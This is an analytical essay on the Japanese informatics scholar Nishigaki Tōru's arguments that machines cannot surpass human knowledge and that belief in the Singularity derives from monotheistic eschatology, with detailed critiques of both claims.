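# Nishigaki Tōru's reading of Singularity belief as monotheistic eschatology

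## Nishigaki and the hypothesis he answers

Nishigaki Tōru (西垣通, born 1948) is a Japanese computer engineer who became a scholar of information. He founded fundamental informatics (基礎情報学), a theory that starts from the meaning things have for a living being. In his 2018 book *AI原論* (*AI genron*, roughly "Principles of AI"), subtitled "God's Rule and Human Freedom", he challenges the Singularity hypothesis, the forecast that machine intelligence will surpass human intelligence around 2045 and transform human life.

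Nishigaki makes two claims against the Singularity hypothesis. He argues that machines cannot reach the superhuman knowledge its proponents predict. He also argues that the hope that they will comes from monotheism, by which he means Christian thought with ancient Judaism at its core. A reader could accept either claim and reject the other, because the second is about the people who hold this hope rather than about machines.

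### From mainframes to philosophy

Nishigaki studied mathematical engineering at the University of Tokyo and joined Hitachi as a software researcher. In *To the Future of People and Information Technology*, a conversation published by the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), he recalls designing a mathematical model of a mainframe's operating system. In 1980 he went to Stanford as a visiting scholar. The second AI boom was under way there, and its most popular product was the expert system, a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules and draws conclusions from them. Developers hoped such programs would stand in for doctors and lawyers. Nishigaki credits Stanford's lively research on science, technology and society with making him look at his own work from a social standpoint.

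Back in Japan he worked for a time on the fifth-generation computer, a large national project to build machines for logical inference. Hard work at a factory site damaged his health, and in the late 1980s he moved to university teaching. The boom ended soon afterwards. By then he had begun to study AI as a philosophical question, mostly through recent French philosophy. In 2000 he joined the founding staff of the University of Tokyo's Graduate School of Interdisciplinary Information Studies, where he developed fundamental informatics.

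Nishigaki told JST that Japanese AI failed in the 1980s because its makers put intense effort into the technology and mostly ignored the ideas behind AI, its meaning and its likely effect on society. This is one participant's view some thirty years later, and it can hardly be the whole story. The expert-systems business also collapsed in the United States, even though the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been attacking the field's assumptions there since the 1960s. But Nishigaki's belief that a national programme failed for lack of philosophy does explain why he, as an engineer, asks what philosophy underlies the next boom. In the same conversation, he said that arguments over the Singularity hypothesis become confused unless one considers where the speaker stands, because people's values rest on their social systems and cultures.

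### The forecast

In mathematics and physics, a singularity is a point where the normal description breaks down, such as the centre of a black hole. *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015), published in the advertising company Dentsu's magazine Dentsu-ho, credits the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the American inventor Ray Kurzweil with popularising the technological sense of the word. Nishigaki answers Kurzweil's version, which became widely known through his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

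Kurzweil starts from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that technology improves exponentially, in genome analysis and communication speeds as well as in computer chips. In 2015 the supercomputer developer Saito Motoaki told a Tokyo audience, as Dentsu-ho reported, that performance had grown a trillionfold between the first microprocessor in 1971 and 2011, and that at the same pace the factor would reach 1,126 trillion by 2021. These figures amount to one doubling a year, since 2 to the power of 40 is about 1.1 trillion and 2 to the power of 50 about 1,126 trillion. At that rate, each decade multiplies performance by roughly a thousand, so growth that looked negligible for years comes to look like an explosion.

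The curve alone does not yield a date, however. An exponential curve has no singular point, since it is finite at every moment and has the same shape everywhere. To get from faster computers to superintelligence (a machine intelligence far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field), Kurzweil has to connect computing power to thought, and he does so through the brain. Yamamoto, in *Nishigaki, Toru, AI Genron*, a detailed review of Nishigaki's book from 2019, names the two parts of this connection. One is reverse engineering, in which researchers work out how the brain functions and reproduce its mechanisms on a computer. The other is mind uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a machine. The forecast's main philosophical assumptions are that the brain is a mechanism and that a computer can run that mechanism. If both are true, minds can speed up as hardware does.

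In Dentsu-ho's summary, Kurzweil predicts that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics will converge. By "robotics" he means something close to strong AI, a machine with every mental function of the human brain, including self-awareness. He expects that humans will then overcome ageing and death and merge with their machines, and that the whole universe will eventually become intelligent. Nishigaki treats these predictions as a form of transhumanism, the movement to overcome human biological limits through technology. He was not alone in seeing something religious in the predicted victory over death. The Dentsu-ho article, written for business readers, acknowledged that some people might dismiss such predictions as cult-like.

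### How the debate reached Japan

Japanese researchers and engineers had discussed the Singularity now and then for years, and according to Dentsu-ho the idea strongly influenced the "New 30-Year Vision" that the technology group SoftBank released in 2010. The general public became interested later. Dentsu-ho wrote in November 2015 that even two years before, probably few people would have reacted to the number 2045. On 29 September 2015 the Japanese edition of *WIRED* held a "Tokyo Singularity Summit" with the economy ministry as co-host. Dentsu-ho reported that tickets sold out quickly, the organisers added a satellite venue, and more than 600 people came, a record for the Japanese *WIRED*'s events.

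The change in between was deep learning, the training of many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data. At the summit Matsuo Yutaka of the University of Tokyo pointed to image recognition, where computers had made little progress for decades. In February 2015 Microsoft reached an error rate of 4.9 per cent, against 5.1 per cent for humans, and Google reached 4.8 per cent a month later. Then Google's AlphaGo program beat a world champion at Go. Hitachi Hyoron's *オープンな価値創造を実現するプラットフォーム／AI* ("Platforms for Open Value Creation/AI"), a history of Hitachi's technology, describes how deep learning led people to see Kurzweil's date as realistic.

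Newspaper coverage gives a rough measure of the boom. The management scholar Nasuno (那須野), in *第3次AIブームと企業におけるAIの活用* ("The Third AI Boom and the Use of AI in Companies"), searched the website of the business daily *Nikkei* for articles containing the term "AI". He found 574 for 2015, 2,106 for 2016, 4,110 for 2017 and 5,662 for 2018, after which the number began to fall. Most of these articles may not have discussed the Singularity, but by this measure Japanese interest in AI peaked in 2018, the year Nishigaki published *AI genron*.

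Much of the public argument was about jobs. When Hitachi interviewed Nishigaki, its former engineer, for *AIの真の可能性を見極めよ* ("Discern the True Potential of AI"), its introduction mentioned AlphaGo, the 2045 date and the fear that machines would take people's work. Other scholars were also sceptical. FPCJ's *AI and Humans* (2017), a digest by Japan's foreign press centre, reports that Sakai Kuniyoshi, a professor at the University of Tokyo, called the fear of losing jobs at the Singularity an "unwarranted concern" in a discussion with the shogi player Habu Yoshiharu in the monthly *Chuokoron* in April 2017. Nishigaki raises a more basic objection by asking what sort of knowledge the forecasters expect from a machine, and how they came to expect it.

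### Information as meaning

His answer depends on a theory of information that he had been developing since the early 2000s. In *基礎情報学の射程* ("The Range of Fundamental Informatics"), he introduces it by asking whether someone can say, without contradiction, that a book was thick but contained little information. In the standard theory, which the engineer Claude Shannon created for telecommunications, the amount of information in an event depends only on how probable the event is. An event of probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so the toss of a fair coin carries one bit, whatever depends on the outcome. Shannon knew that he was leaving meaning out, but Nishigaki objects that later writers applied the model to human communication as if nothing were missing. He defines information instead as that which has significance for a living being, where significance means value for its life and need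 not involve words. Hashimoto (2011), in *Autopoiesis, Observation and Informatics*, quotes the more technical definition from Nishigaki's 2004 book, "a pattern by which a living thing generates patterns".

In an example adapted from Nishigaki, a woman reads a novel, and it stirs up impressions and memories that nobody else has. This inner change is *life information*. When she puts some of it into words, which other people can use too, she produces *social information*. She then emails the words to a friend. The software handles the characters by rules that have nothing to do with their meaning, and characters in this detached state are *mechanical information*, the only kind that Shannon's theory measures. Her friend draws on his own memories to understand the message, so it means something slightly different to him. The difference is greater between species. Nishigaki told JST that dogs,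 cats and insects each see the world with their own eyes, and each has its own *umwelt*, or perceptual world. If the friend's dog looks at the screen, the same light enters its eyes, but the dog does not perceive a message.

All mechanical information is also social information, and all social information is also life information. Nishigaki calls it a beginner's mistake to equate life information with DNA, social information with the mass media, and mechanical information with digital files. Characters stored on a server keep their meaning in a latent form, which becomes active again when a living being reads them.

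Nishigaki uses autopoiesis to explain why meaning cannot travel with the signal. Autopoiesis is the property of a system that continually produces itself, which the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed as the mark of living things. Maturana had shone light of different wavelengths into pigeons' eyes and found no clear correlation between the wavelengths and the patterns of excitation in the retina. He concluded that the bird's nervous system interprets the world by reference to its own past experience, and in that sense is closed. If minds are closed in the same way, meaning never passes from one person to another. Nishigaki accepts this and explains why communication still seems to work. In a company meeting, one employee makes a remark and another agrees or objects. Each is thinking privately, but the company limits what counts as a relevant contribution, and as long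 as the exchange continues, an observer can treat it as if information had passed between them.

The theory is in some tension with its own sources. Varela regarded the notion of information as unnecessary for understanding life, as Nishida (2011) points out in *The Relationship between Autopoiesis Theory and Biosemiotics*, and Hashimoto admits that it may seem strange to rank companies above minds when autopoiesis theory rejects hierarchy. Nishigaki responds that every description of a system depends on an observer, so a mind that looks constrained from the company's standpoint can look free from its own. He also applies this to science, calling supposedly objective knowledge "pseudo-objective" because it holds only by the standards of some community of specialists. Someone who starts from this position has good reason to doubt absolute knowledge (絶対知), universal truth independent of any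 observer, before examining any machines. Since Nishigaki thinks the Singularity hypothesis seeks absolute knowledge, his theory of information settles a good part of the dispute in advance, and a critic should probably start with that theory.

### *AI genron* and the other books

Nishigaki set out the theory in *Fundamental Informatics: From Life to Society* (2004) and followed it with *The Informatic Turn* (2005). His own list dates the second volume of *Fundamental Informatics* to 2008, but Hashimoto dates it to 2009. In 2012 he published an introduction whose title means roughly "knowledge that connects life and machines". *What Is "Justice" in the Internet Society?* (2014) is more practical. In it he wanted to connect the decisions of AI systems with public philosophy, balancing the good of the whole community against the basic rights of each member. *The Frontier of Fundamental Informatics*,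 subtitled "Can Artificial Intelligence Live in its Own World?", is close in subject to *AI genron*. Yoneyama (2019) reviewed it for the journal *Socio-Informatics*.

*AI genron* has six chapters, which Yamamoto summarises one by one:

1. "Do Machines Have Minds?" goes through the three AI booms and poses the question of the whole book: does knowledge serve the survival of living beings, or does it aim at absolute truth?
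2. "General-Purpose AI Networks" deals with deep learning, Kurzweil's hypothesis and the idea that many specialised AIs, linked through the cloud, might add up to a general one.
3. "Speculative Realism" turns to the French philosopher Quentin Meillassoux, who holds that humans can speak of a reality that does not depend on them. Nishigaki considers whether this could give AI research the foundation it lacks.
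4. "The Future Made by Life and AI" explains why he does not think it can, and then takes up free will and responsibility.
5. "AI and Monotheism" contains the religious argument.
6. "The Truth about AI" draws the threads together and recommends *intelligence amplification*, the use of computers to strengthen human abilities.

Nishigaki spends four chapters arguing that the hope for superhuman knowledge has no sound basis. He then turns to religion in the fifth to explain why people in Europe and America find that hope so easy to hold.

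Nishigaki's theory of information is easier to find in English than his argument about religion. An English version of his 2003 paper on autopoiesis and fundamental informatics is online. *The ethics in Japanese information society* (2006) applies the theory to ethics, drawing on Varela and Buddhist thought, and in a 2009 article Nishigaki and Takenouchi Tadashi ask who observes the "infosphere". All of these are about a decade older than *AI genron*. Yamamoto's review of the book is in Japanese, with a short English abstract that includes one sentence on monotheism.

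## Why Nishigaki holds that machines cannot surpass human knowledge

As Yamamoto reports it, Nishigaki's case against superhuman machines begins with a confusion about what AI is for.

### Two aims

Nishigaki thinks AI researchers have never settled whether they want knowledge that serves survival or absolute knowledge. In the first boom, in the 1950s and 1960s, they hoped to reach absolute truths by combining logical symbols at high speed. In the 1980s they turned to useful knowledge, deriving new propositions from those of experts. In the third boom they hope for a machine with a mind and feelings like a human's, but Nishigaki thinks their basic approach has not changed.

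Researchers and the general public also share what he calls naive realism, the belief that an objective world surrounds us and that we take part in it. He says that Descartes and Leibniz established this belief and that philosophers since Kant have dismantled it, but AI research is still far removed from their work. Under naive realism, the truth about the world is the same for every observer, so a machine could in principle come to hold all of it. But if knowledge is whatever helps a particular creature live in its surroundings, nobody can say what holding all of it would mean.

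Much AI research has neither aim. An engineer who builds a program to translate contracts or recognise tumours wants it to do that job well, and measures how often it succeeds. Such a program can become better at its job than any human without being alive or possessing universal truth. Superintelligence, too, only requires outdoing humans. Nishigaki requires much more, and most of the difficulties in his later steps result from that requirement.

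### Rules for changing rules

Nishigaki then separates living things from machines. He draws on a group of theories he calls neo-cybernetics, which includes autopoiesis theory. Its supporters try to describe a living thing from its own point of view. On this basis, he classes machines as open, heteronomous systems, since people outside them set their rules and can observe how they work. He classes living things as closed, autonomous systems, which make and change their own rules.

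Nishigaki applies this division even to machines that learn, because engineers fix the rules by which those machines change. A neural network turns an input *x* into an output *f*(*x*, *w*), where *w* is a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training replaces *w* with *w*′ = *g*(*w*, data), so the network's rule of operation changes. But engineers chose the training procedure *g*, and anyone with the same numbers, data and random seeds could repeat the calculation. If engineers write a program that modifies *g*, they have fixed the rules one level further up. A living thing also adjusts its way of operating to its environment by a rule for changing rules, or meta-rule. Nishigaki holds that this meta-rule changes too, and that no outside observer can see or predict how. Predicting how an AI will change may be hard in practice, but it is possible in principle.

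In *The Future of Kokoro in the AI Era*, a short statement in English about the *kokoro*, or heart and mind, Nishigaki says that organisms follow "self-referentially determined rules" while machines act only as someone has directed or programmed them. Some AI programs are complex and opaque enough to look autonomous, and he calls these "pseudo-autonomous". He concludes that nobody can sensibly hold a machine accountable for a wrong medical diagnosis.

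That conclusion follows more easily than the one he needs in *AI genron*. A neuroscientist who thinks that brains obey physical laws would say of humans what Nishigaki says of AI, that they are hard to predict in practice but predictable in principle. Nishigaki would reply that brain science studies the mind from outside and captures only one side of it. Even if he is right, unpredictability does not make a system knowledgeable, as the weather shows, and a predictable system can still be capable. An engineer could in principle work out every move of a chess program with pencil and paper, and she would still lose to it. In practice, she finds out what it will play by running it. A machine's heteronomy may determine who is responsible for its errors, but it does not obviously limit how much the machine can get right.

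### Cats and yellowtail

Nishigaki also draws on a 2012 experiment in which Google researchers trained a large neural network on unlabeled still images from YouTube videos. One unit in the network came to respond strongly to cats' faces. Enthusiasts concluded that AI had begun to learn, by itself, concepts that work in human society. Nishigaki answers that the network had sorted patterns in a way that happened to match a human category.

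For contrast, Yamamoto relates, Nishigaki uses the example of a Japanese supermarket, where *hamachi* means farmed yellowtail and *buri* means wild yellowtail. The fish are the same species, but shoppers distinguish them by where they grew up, which matters because of what people want to eat and pay for. A program that groups pictures by appearance has no basis for making this distinction. Nishigaki concludes that deep learning, though useful, works on a different level from human concepts.

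The example works well against the claims people made for the cat experiment, but it is weaker as evidence of a general limit on machines. A human who sees only photographs of two fillets may not be able to tell them apart either, and in the shop she reads the label. The missing information is in how people talk about fish. A language model, a network that learns from text to predict how a passage continues, can explain the difference between *hamachi* and *buri* because cooks and fishmongers have written about it.

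Nishigaki can still say that the model has never bought or eaten a fish and that nothing in its existence depends on the difference. This follows directly from his definition of information. But his argument has then shifted from whether the model can draw the distinction to whether it understands the words, and a forecast of superhuman performance depends on whether it can draw the distinction.

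### The contradiction charged to Kurzweil

Nishigaki objects that Kurzweil's two methods, reverse engineering the brain and mind uploading, both imitate human knowledge. The human brain is imperfect, so a copy would be imperfect too, and it is hard to see how the copy could find absolute knowledge by itself. He therefore accuses Kurzweil and other transhumanists of a serious contradiction, because they pursue absolute knowledge with methods that can produce only human knowledge.

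The premises do not show that the plan is contradictory. By Yamamoto's account, Nishigaki argues that imitating human knowledge does not *necessarily* lead to absolute knowledge, which means only that the plan may fail. Kurzweil's forecast also does not require absolute knowledge, since it comes true if machines far outdo humans. A copied brain that ran a thousand times faster than the original would do a year's thinking in under nine hours, and its owners could run many copies at once. It would keep its human blind spots but still get through more work than any human team.

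Imitation can also be a starting point for surpassing people. The AlphaGo program first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then played against itself until it was better than they were. This was possible because the rules of Go determine the winner, regardless of what humans think of the moves.

Kurzweil predicts that the whole universe will become intelligent, which is closer to the absolute knowledge Nishigaki has in mind. Nishigaki believes that this ambition has a religious source, but a forecaster could predict the Singularity without sharing that ambition.

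His other objection to the brain route does not depend on absolute knowledge. He says the brain seems to produce the mind only to someone who looks at the mind from outside. If so, an engineer who copied everything that brain science describes would have copied one aspect of a mind, and perhaps no mind at all. This is a real problem for uploading, above all for anyone who hopes to survive death that way. It has less force against the AI of 2026, because the companies behind the leading models trained networks on huge quantities of text and then on tasks whose results a program could check, rather than scanning brains or uploading people.

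Nishigaki regards a cloud network of specialised AIs as the likeliest candidate for something close to strong AI. He still denies that it would surpass human knowledge, because humans specify how it operates and nothing guarantees that it would reach absolute knowledge. But people also design the institutions of science, and those institutions have produced far more knowledge than their designers had. The second reason is an objection only for people who require such a guarantee.

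### Chance and novelty

In his third chapter, Nishigaki turns to Meillassoux's philosophy. Most philosophers since Kant have held that humans can know the world only as it appears in relation to human thought, a position Meillassoux calls *correlationism*. Meillassoux replies that there are absolute facts independent of us, but none of them is necessary. In his view, the laws of nature are as they are for no reason and could change.

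Nishigaki takes from Meillassoux a distinction between chance and contingency. When someone throws a die, chance determines which of six results comes up, but the six possibilities exist before the throw. *Contingency*, in Meillassoux's sense, means that something can come about that did not belong to any set of possibilities laid out beforehand, perhaps even a new law. Possibilities within such a set are *potentialities*, and the power to bring about something outside any such set is *virtuality*.

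Nishigaki argues that machines deal only with potentialities, because they build a probability model from past data and use it to answer. Living things must also survive in situations none of them has met before, so they also participate in virtuality. His main example is the origin of life. He adds that life takes place in time that passes moment by moment and cannot be repeated, whereas a machine depends on processing what has already happened. He concludes that AI cannot exceed humans as long as algorithms govern it.

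Deguchi Yasuo, a philosopher at Kyoto University, makes almost the same distinction. In a talk for Japan's National Institute of Informatics in April 2026, he called AI a "probability machine". He meant that nobody can predict what it will do on a single occasion, but the relative frequencies of its behaviours are already fixed, whereas a human being's become fixed only afterwards. Yet Deguchi says in the same talk that AI is already overtaking humans at processing information and producing content, and in slides for Japan's communications ministry he describes it as coming to surpass them in intellectual ability. So one can accept nearly everything Nishigaki says about chance and still reject his conclusion that machines cannot surpass human knowledge.

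The inference fails because he treats two limits as one. A set of possible outputs can be fixed in advance without being contained in past data, just as human authors write new books with a fixed alphabet. A language model that chooses each word or piece of a word from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 50,000 to the power of 20, or about 10⁹⁴, possible passages of just twenty pieces, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Longer passages include every theory that anyone will ever write down with that vocabulary. Hardly any of these possible passages occur in the training data.

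Meillassoux's philosophy also fits Nishigaki's argument poorly. Meillassoux holds that the world as a whole is contingent and that new things appear in it without any reason, which gives no grounds for limiting them to living matter. In his fourth chapter, Nishigaki also rejects Meillassoux's realism as a foundation for AI. Meillassoux relies on scientific statements about the time before life existed, which Nishigaki regards as hypotheses, part of a "story about the world" that scientists currently believe and may revise. Nishigaki returns to correlationism, which suits his emphasis on the observer but removes the metaphysics that supported the distinction between potentiality and virtuality.

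A more modest version of the worry is easier to defend. In a review of Helga Nowotny's book *In AI We Trust*, Herzfeld explains that Nowotny fears people who depend on predictive algorithms will slide into a future determined largely by their past. The philosopher Shannon Vallor likewise describes current AI programs as reflections of the past. Both worry about what people will do with machine predictions, and they can be right about that even if machines sometimes produce something new.

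### New theorems

Mathematics is a hard test for the claim about novelty, since a theorem is new only if nobody has proved it before. Keiso Biblio (2024) recounts, in the preface to a book on the philosophy of AI, that the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would discover and prove an important mathematical theorem within ten years. No computer had done so by 1968. In 1972 Hubert Dreyfus concluded that researchers could expect hardly any further important progress in AI.

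By autumn 2026 machines were routinely proving new theorems. In November Konno Hokuto, who teaches mathematics at the University of Tokyo, wrote in a note on AI for prospective graduate students that people would remember 2026 as the year AI's effect on mathematics crossed a threshold. So many established questions had never been put to an AI that a person could get a "new result" simply by asking. He also considers a future in which AI adds correct facts, each confirmed by the proof-checking program Lean, faster than humans can understand them. The theorems machines had already proved were in nobody's data. If knowledge includes knowing that a theorem is true and being able to prove it, machines have gone beyond what humans knew.

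Nishigaki's best reply is that succeeding under fixed rules does not make a machine autonomous. Humans decided what counts as a proof, and in the cases Konno describes they also asked the question. The machine searched within those limits. Recent progress fits this reply. In archive.tw's *Recent AI breakthroughs* (2026), an interview from July, a researcher says it was already clear that AI would advance fast at anything with a fixed rule and an easily verifiable score. Go and mathematics with a proof checker meet both conditions, but there is no fixed rule or easily verifiable score for deciding which questions deserve an answer.

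The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity that can make the reply more exact. Kobayashi Shigeru set them out in a talk to Japan's AI society in June 2026. *Combinational* creativity joins ideas from different places, *exploratory* creativity searches within a given framework, and *transformational* creativity changes the framework itself. Nishigaki could accept that machines are capable of the first two and hold that only living things are capable of the third.

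This defence would apply to human mathematicians as well as machines. Once mathematicians have fixed a set of axioms and rules of inference, a simple program can list every valid proof one after another, and given unlimited time it will reach every theorem that follows from them. In that sense, a machine that proves a theorem only realises a potentiality that was there from the start, but so does a human who proves it. If proving a hard theorem counts as producing something new, then machines produce new things, and if it does not, then most of human mathematics is not new either. By relying on this defence, Nishigaki would also keep the claim that machines are not autonomous but give up the claim that they cannot surpass human knowledge.

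Konno's view of mathematics suggests a better position for Nishigaki. Konno sees little meaning in a pile of verified facts that nobody understands. He thinks that people, as living creatures, have to work through simple cases by hand to understand mathematics. Once AI has answered the existing questions, he expects people with deep experience of this work to lead the field. Nishigaki could say much the same, since in his terms a theorem becomes information in the full sense only when it matters to someone. He could then accept that machines can outdo humans at finding truths, while holding that those truths need humans to have any meaning.

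### *AI jinruigaku* and the "third way"

Nishigaki returned to the subject in *AI人類学* (*AI jinruigaku*, "AI Anthropology"), published by Kodansha in May 2026 and subtitled roughly "Super-ethics in the Age of Generative AI". According to the National Diet Library's record, the book opens with a part on doubts about generative AI, and its first chapter moves from deep learning and large language models to the Singularity hypothesis. Kodansha presents the book as the successor to *AI genron* after eight years. The publisher says that conversational AI has spread too far for society to turn back, and that Nishigaki points to a "third way" that neither simply affirms nor simply denies AI.

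In an interview with the Asahi newspaper's magazine GLOBE+ from the same month, Nishigaki praises the engineering behind generative AI. He describes it as statistically processing an enormous quantity of text and calculating which word should follow which, so that the result sounds plausible. When a small child says "I'm hungry", he says, the words come from the needs of a body, but a machine's sentences have nothing of that kind behind them. He also mentions a Japanese hit song from just after the war, in which the singer knows how an apple feels although it says nothing. Apples have no feelings, but people understand the line the first time they hear it, and he credits this to an imagination that lets them understand metaphor and sympathise with others.

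Nishigaki says that human thinking consists of *abduction*, reasoning from an observation to the hypothesis that best explains it. For example, someone who finds the ground wet in the morning supposes that it rained overnight, though a neighbour may have watered it or a pipe may have leaked. People form different hypotheses because they draw on different experiences, and he argues that this is how they cope with entirely new situations. In his view, AI cannot cope with such situations because it has only past data.

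The example of wet ground, which either rain or a sprinkler could have caused, does not help him much. It is a standard textbook exercise in AI, and a program can solve it by multiplying each cause's prior probability by the probability that it would wet the ground. The harder part of abduction is thinking of an explanation that nobody has listed, and there the new mathematics is evidence against him, at least where a checker can tell good ideas from bad ones. His point about the variety of human experience is stronger, because millions of people who consult the same few models may well end up with fewer hypotheses between them.

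In practice, his middle course means that people should use AI for things they can judge themselves, and should keep the initiative. He approves of asking it for a forgotten Chinese character or having it check English writing, because the user can more or less tell whether the answer is right. He wants schools to be cautious with generative AI, and thinks it the height of folly to train children to use it while they are still acquiring language.

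This is sensible advice for homework, and it suits a machine that knows no more than its user, but it gives less guidance when the machine knows more. A mathematician who receives a proof she could not have found can check it line by line, or have Lean check it, but a patient with an unfamiliar diagnosis has no such check. People who followed the rule strictly would have to refuse AI's help in exactly the cases where it knows more than they do.

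## How Nishigaki traces the Singularity to monotheism

In the fifth chapter of *AI genron*, Nishigaki explains the hope for superhuman machines through a history that runs from ancient Judaism to present-day American business. Yamamoto summarises the chapter in enough detail to show each link, but readers have to infer some of the matches between religious doctrines and features of Singularity belief.

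### The ancestry of computer scientists

Nishigaki begins by observing that Kurzweil, the founders of Google and many other outstanding computer scientists are of Jewish descent, and he stresses Jewish influence in the field.

The appeal to ancestry is the weakest evidence in the chapter, because ancestry does not show what anyone believes. Kurzweil's parents were secular Jews from Austria who gave him his religious education in a Unitarian church. Unitarians are named for their rejection of the Trinity, the doctrine on which Nishigaki later relies. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, spent his first years in the officially atheist Soviet Union. Joseph Weizenbaum, whose Jewish family escaped Nazi Germany, became one of the fiercest critics of AI, so Jewish descent alone cannot explain Kurzweil's enthusiasm.

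Yamamoto's wording leaves some doubt about what Nishigaki meant. The usual Japanese idiom for descent is to "draw the blood" (*chi*) of a people, but the review has the character for "knowledge", which is also read *chi*. This may be a misprint or a pun. If Nishigaki meant an intellectual inheritance, he would need to show what these people read or learned, because their ancestry alone would not establish it.

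The remark also invites ethnic stereotyping. The idea that Jews steer powerful industries is an old antisemitic theme, and it has had an audience in Japan, where Uno Masami's *If You Understand the Jews, You Will Understand the World* was a bestseller in 1986. Nishigaki's tone is admiring, and nothing in Yamamoto's account suggests that he alleges a conspiracy. But he does associate an idea with an ethnic group, and he doesn't need to. If monotheism shaped European and American culture, it could have influenced engineers of any ancestry.

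### Creator, logos and election

Nishigaki says three ideas explain transhumanism. The first is that one God, who has a plan of salvation, created the universe. The second is that the universe's design is written in *logos*, a rational order that correct reasoning can uncover. The third is that only chosen people, the clergy, can interpret logos and work towards justice.

Belief in a creator makes it easier to expect an intelligence above our own, since anyone who believes in God already thinks a higher intelligence exists. In his May 2026 interview with GLOBE+, Nishigaki calls the computer a challenge to this "being beyond humans". The plan of salvation matches the forecasters' confidence that history has a direction. The parallel is imperfect, because the God of Genesis exists before the world. Kurzweil, who answered "Not yet" when an interviewer asked whether God exists, expects people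 to start a process that ends in an intelligent universe.

Jewish and Christian writers adopted the idea of *logos* from Greek philosophy, and the Gospel of John opens with it: "In the beginning was the Word" (*logos* in the Greek). If the world is made of logic and correct inference leads to truth, then a machine that infers faster than people should reach more truth. Nishigaki adds in the interview that, on this view, human thinking is information processing, so a computer can do it.

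Logos is the best supported of the three ideas. Leibniz, whom Nishigaki counts among the founders of naive realism, planned a language in which people could settle disputes by calculation, and he hoped missionaries would use it to spread Christianity. Yet Aristotle worked out a system of logic more than three centuries before Christianity, with no plan of salvation behind it. The word "algorithm" comes from the name of al-Khwarizmi, a Muslim mathematician in ninth-century Baghdad, where scholars also combined belief in one creator with Greek philosophy. Since Nishigaki's definition of monotheism leaves out Islam, it is hard to tell whether he traces the logos idea to belief in one God or to something peculiar to Christian Europe. Present-day AI also fits the logos account rather badly, because engineers gave up writing down the world's order as rules and got better results from statistics.

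Nishigaki compares election, the belief that God has chosen a particular people or group, to the standing of AI experts, who alone seem able to interpret the machine. But he applies the word first to the clergy and later to the rich, whereas in the Hebrew Bible God chooses a whole people and binds them to his commandments. The clergy and the rich have little in common except a status that others lack, and nearly every society has had privileged groups, whatever its religion.

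### Paul and the Trinity

The apostle Paul taught that whoever believes is saved, which opened a Jewish hope to non-Jews. Nishigaki thinks this helped to stabilise Roman society, and that Rome's rulers then recognised Christianity to make use of it. Singularity belief is probably similar in scope, since Kurzweil offers victory over death to the whole species. Nishigaki titles this part of the chapter "Missionary work by the chosen and the spread of information", so he also seems interested in how such a promise spreads.

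Nishigaki's boldest step is to connect AI to the Trinity, the doctrine that God is Father, Son and Holy Spirit in one. The Council of Nicaea adopted it as orthodox in 325, and Nishigaki says it suited rulers. He argues that if the words of Jesus are the words of God, a human who preaches them gains absolute authority, and that Christianity set out to conquer the world with that authority. He also blames the doctrine for the vagueness of AI's aims, because it allows human and God to draw close or even to join. He suggests that people in a culture shaped by that idea easily move from the idea of a machine that imitates a human to the idea of one that knows what God would know.

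The bishops at Nicaea made a narrower decision. Arius, a priest in Alexandria, taught that God had created the Son and that the Son had therefore not always existed. The council condemned this and declared the Son "begotten, not made" and of one substance with the Father. Its creed mentions the Holy Spirit only briefly. The theologian Mizugaki Wataru, in *「神の像」と「人間」* ("The 'Image of God' and 'Man'"), describes the basic doctrines about God and Christ as the result of a long process that ended only with the Council of Chalcedon in 451. That council declared that Christ has a divine and a human nature, united in one person without mixing. Both councils confined the union of God and man to Christ, which arguably set him further apart from everyone else, and neither made preachers divine.

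Nishigaki is right that politics was involved, since the emperor Constantine summoned the bishops to Nicaea and wanted a united church. But Constantine and his co-emperor Licinius had legalised Christianity in 313, twelve years before the council. By 335 Constantine had recalled Arius from exile and banished Athanasius, the best-known defender of the Nicene position. His son Constantius II supported bishops who opposed it. Theodosius did not order his subjects to accept the Trinity until 380. Evidently an emperor could rule with either theology. In *Monotheism as a Political Problem* (1935), the theologian Erik Peterson argued that the Trinity was the less useful of the two to an emperor. He wrote that one God in heaven had served to justify one emperor on earth, and that a God in three persons spoiled the comparison.

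Nishigaki's argument would be stronger if it used *theosis*, the Christian teaching that humans can become godlike. Zimmerman (2008), in *The Singularity*, argues that Kurzweil and similar writers draw on it, knowingly or not, and traces the idea from Paul through Luther to Hegel. Theosis is connected to Nicaea through Athanasius, who held that God became human so that humans might become divine, and that only a Son who was fully God could bring this about. So the Trinity and human ascent belong together in Christian thought, as Nishigaki senses, but the ascent is a gift to believers and does not give the clergy the authority of God.

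### From the Enlightenment to the worship of success

Nishigaki then passes quickly over more than a thousand years. In his account, medieval people lived in dread of divine punishment. The Enlightenment taught people to see themselves as individuals with clear reason, and they began to work together for a free and equal society and for science and technology. This is the basis of what he calls progressivism, which matches the forecasters' assumption that technology keeps improving and that people should welcome it.

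Nishigaki had already given a reason to distrust this outlook in his third chapter, using an image from speculative realism. A living thing survives by ignoring most of the world and picking out what matters to it. It can die by growing ever more indifferent, or by taking an interest in so much that it dissolves. Progressivism encourages people to keep widening their interests, and AI could widen them without limit. Nishigaki takes this as a severe warning that people who shut nothing out will sink into a kind of senility.

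Nishigaki links Calvinism to American-led globalisation. John Calvin taught that God decided in advance whom to save. In Nishigaki's account, "success is the proof" that God has destined someone for salvation, and this idea has influenced a new belief in election that worships money. Under this belief, salvation goes to the rich, although Jesus held out his hand to the poor. The businesses of the rich are also closely tied to logic, evidence and scientific knowledge, which makes their claims hard to dispute. Nishigaki says that research laboratories have come to measure themselves by earnings and short-term status. This would explain why the public listens to technology founders as if wealth had proved them right about the future.

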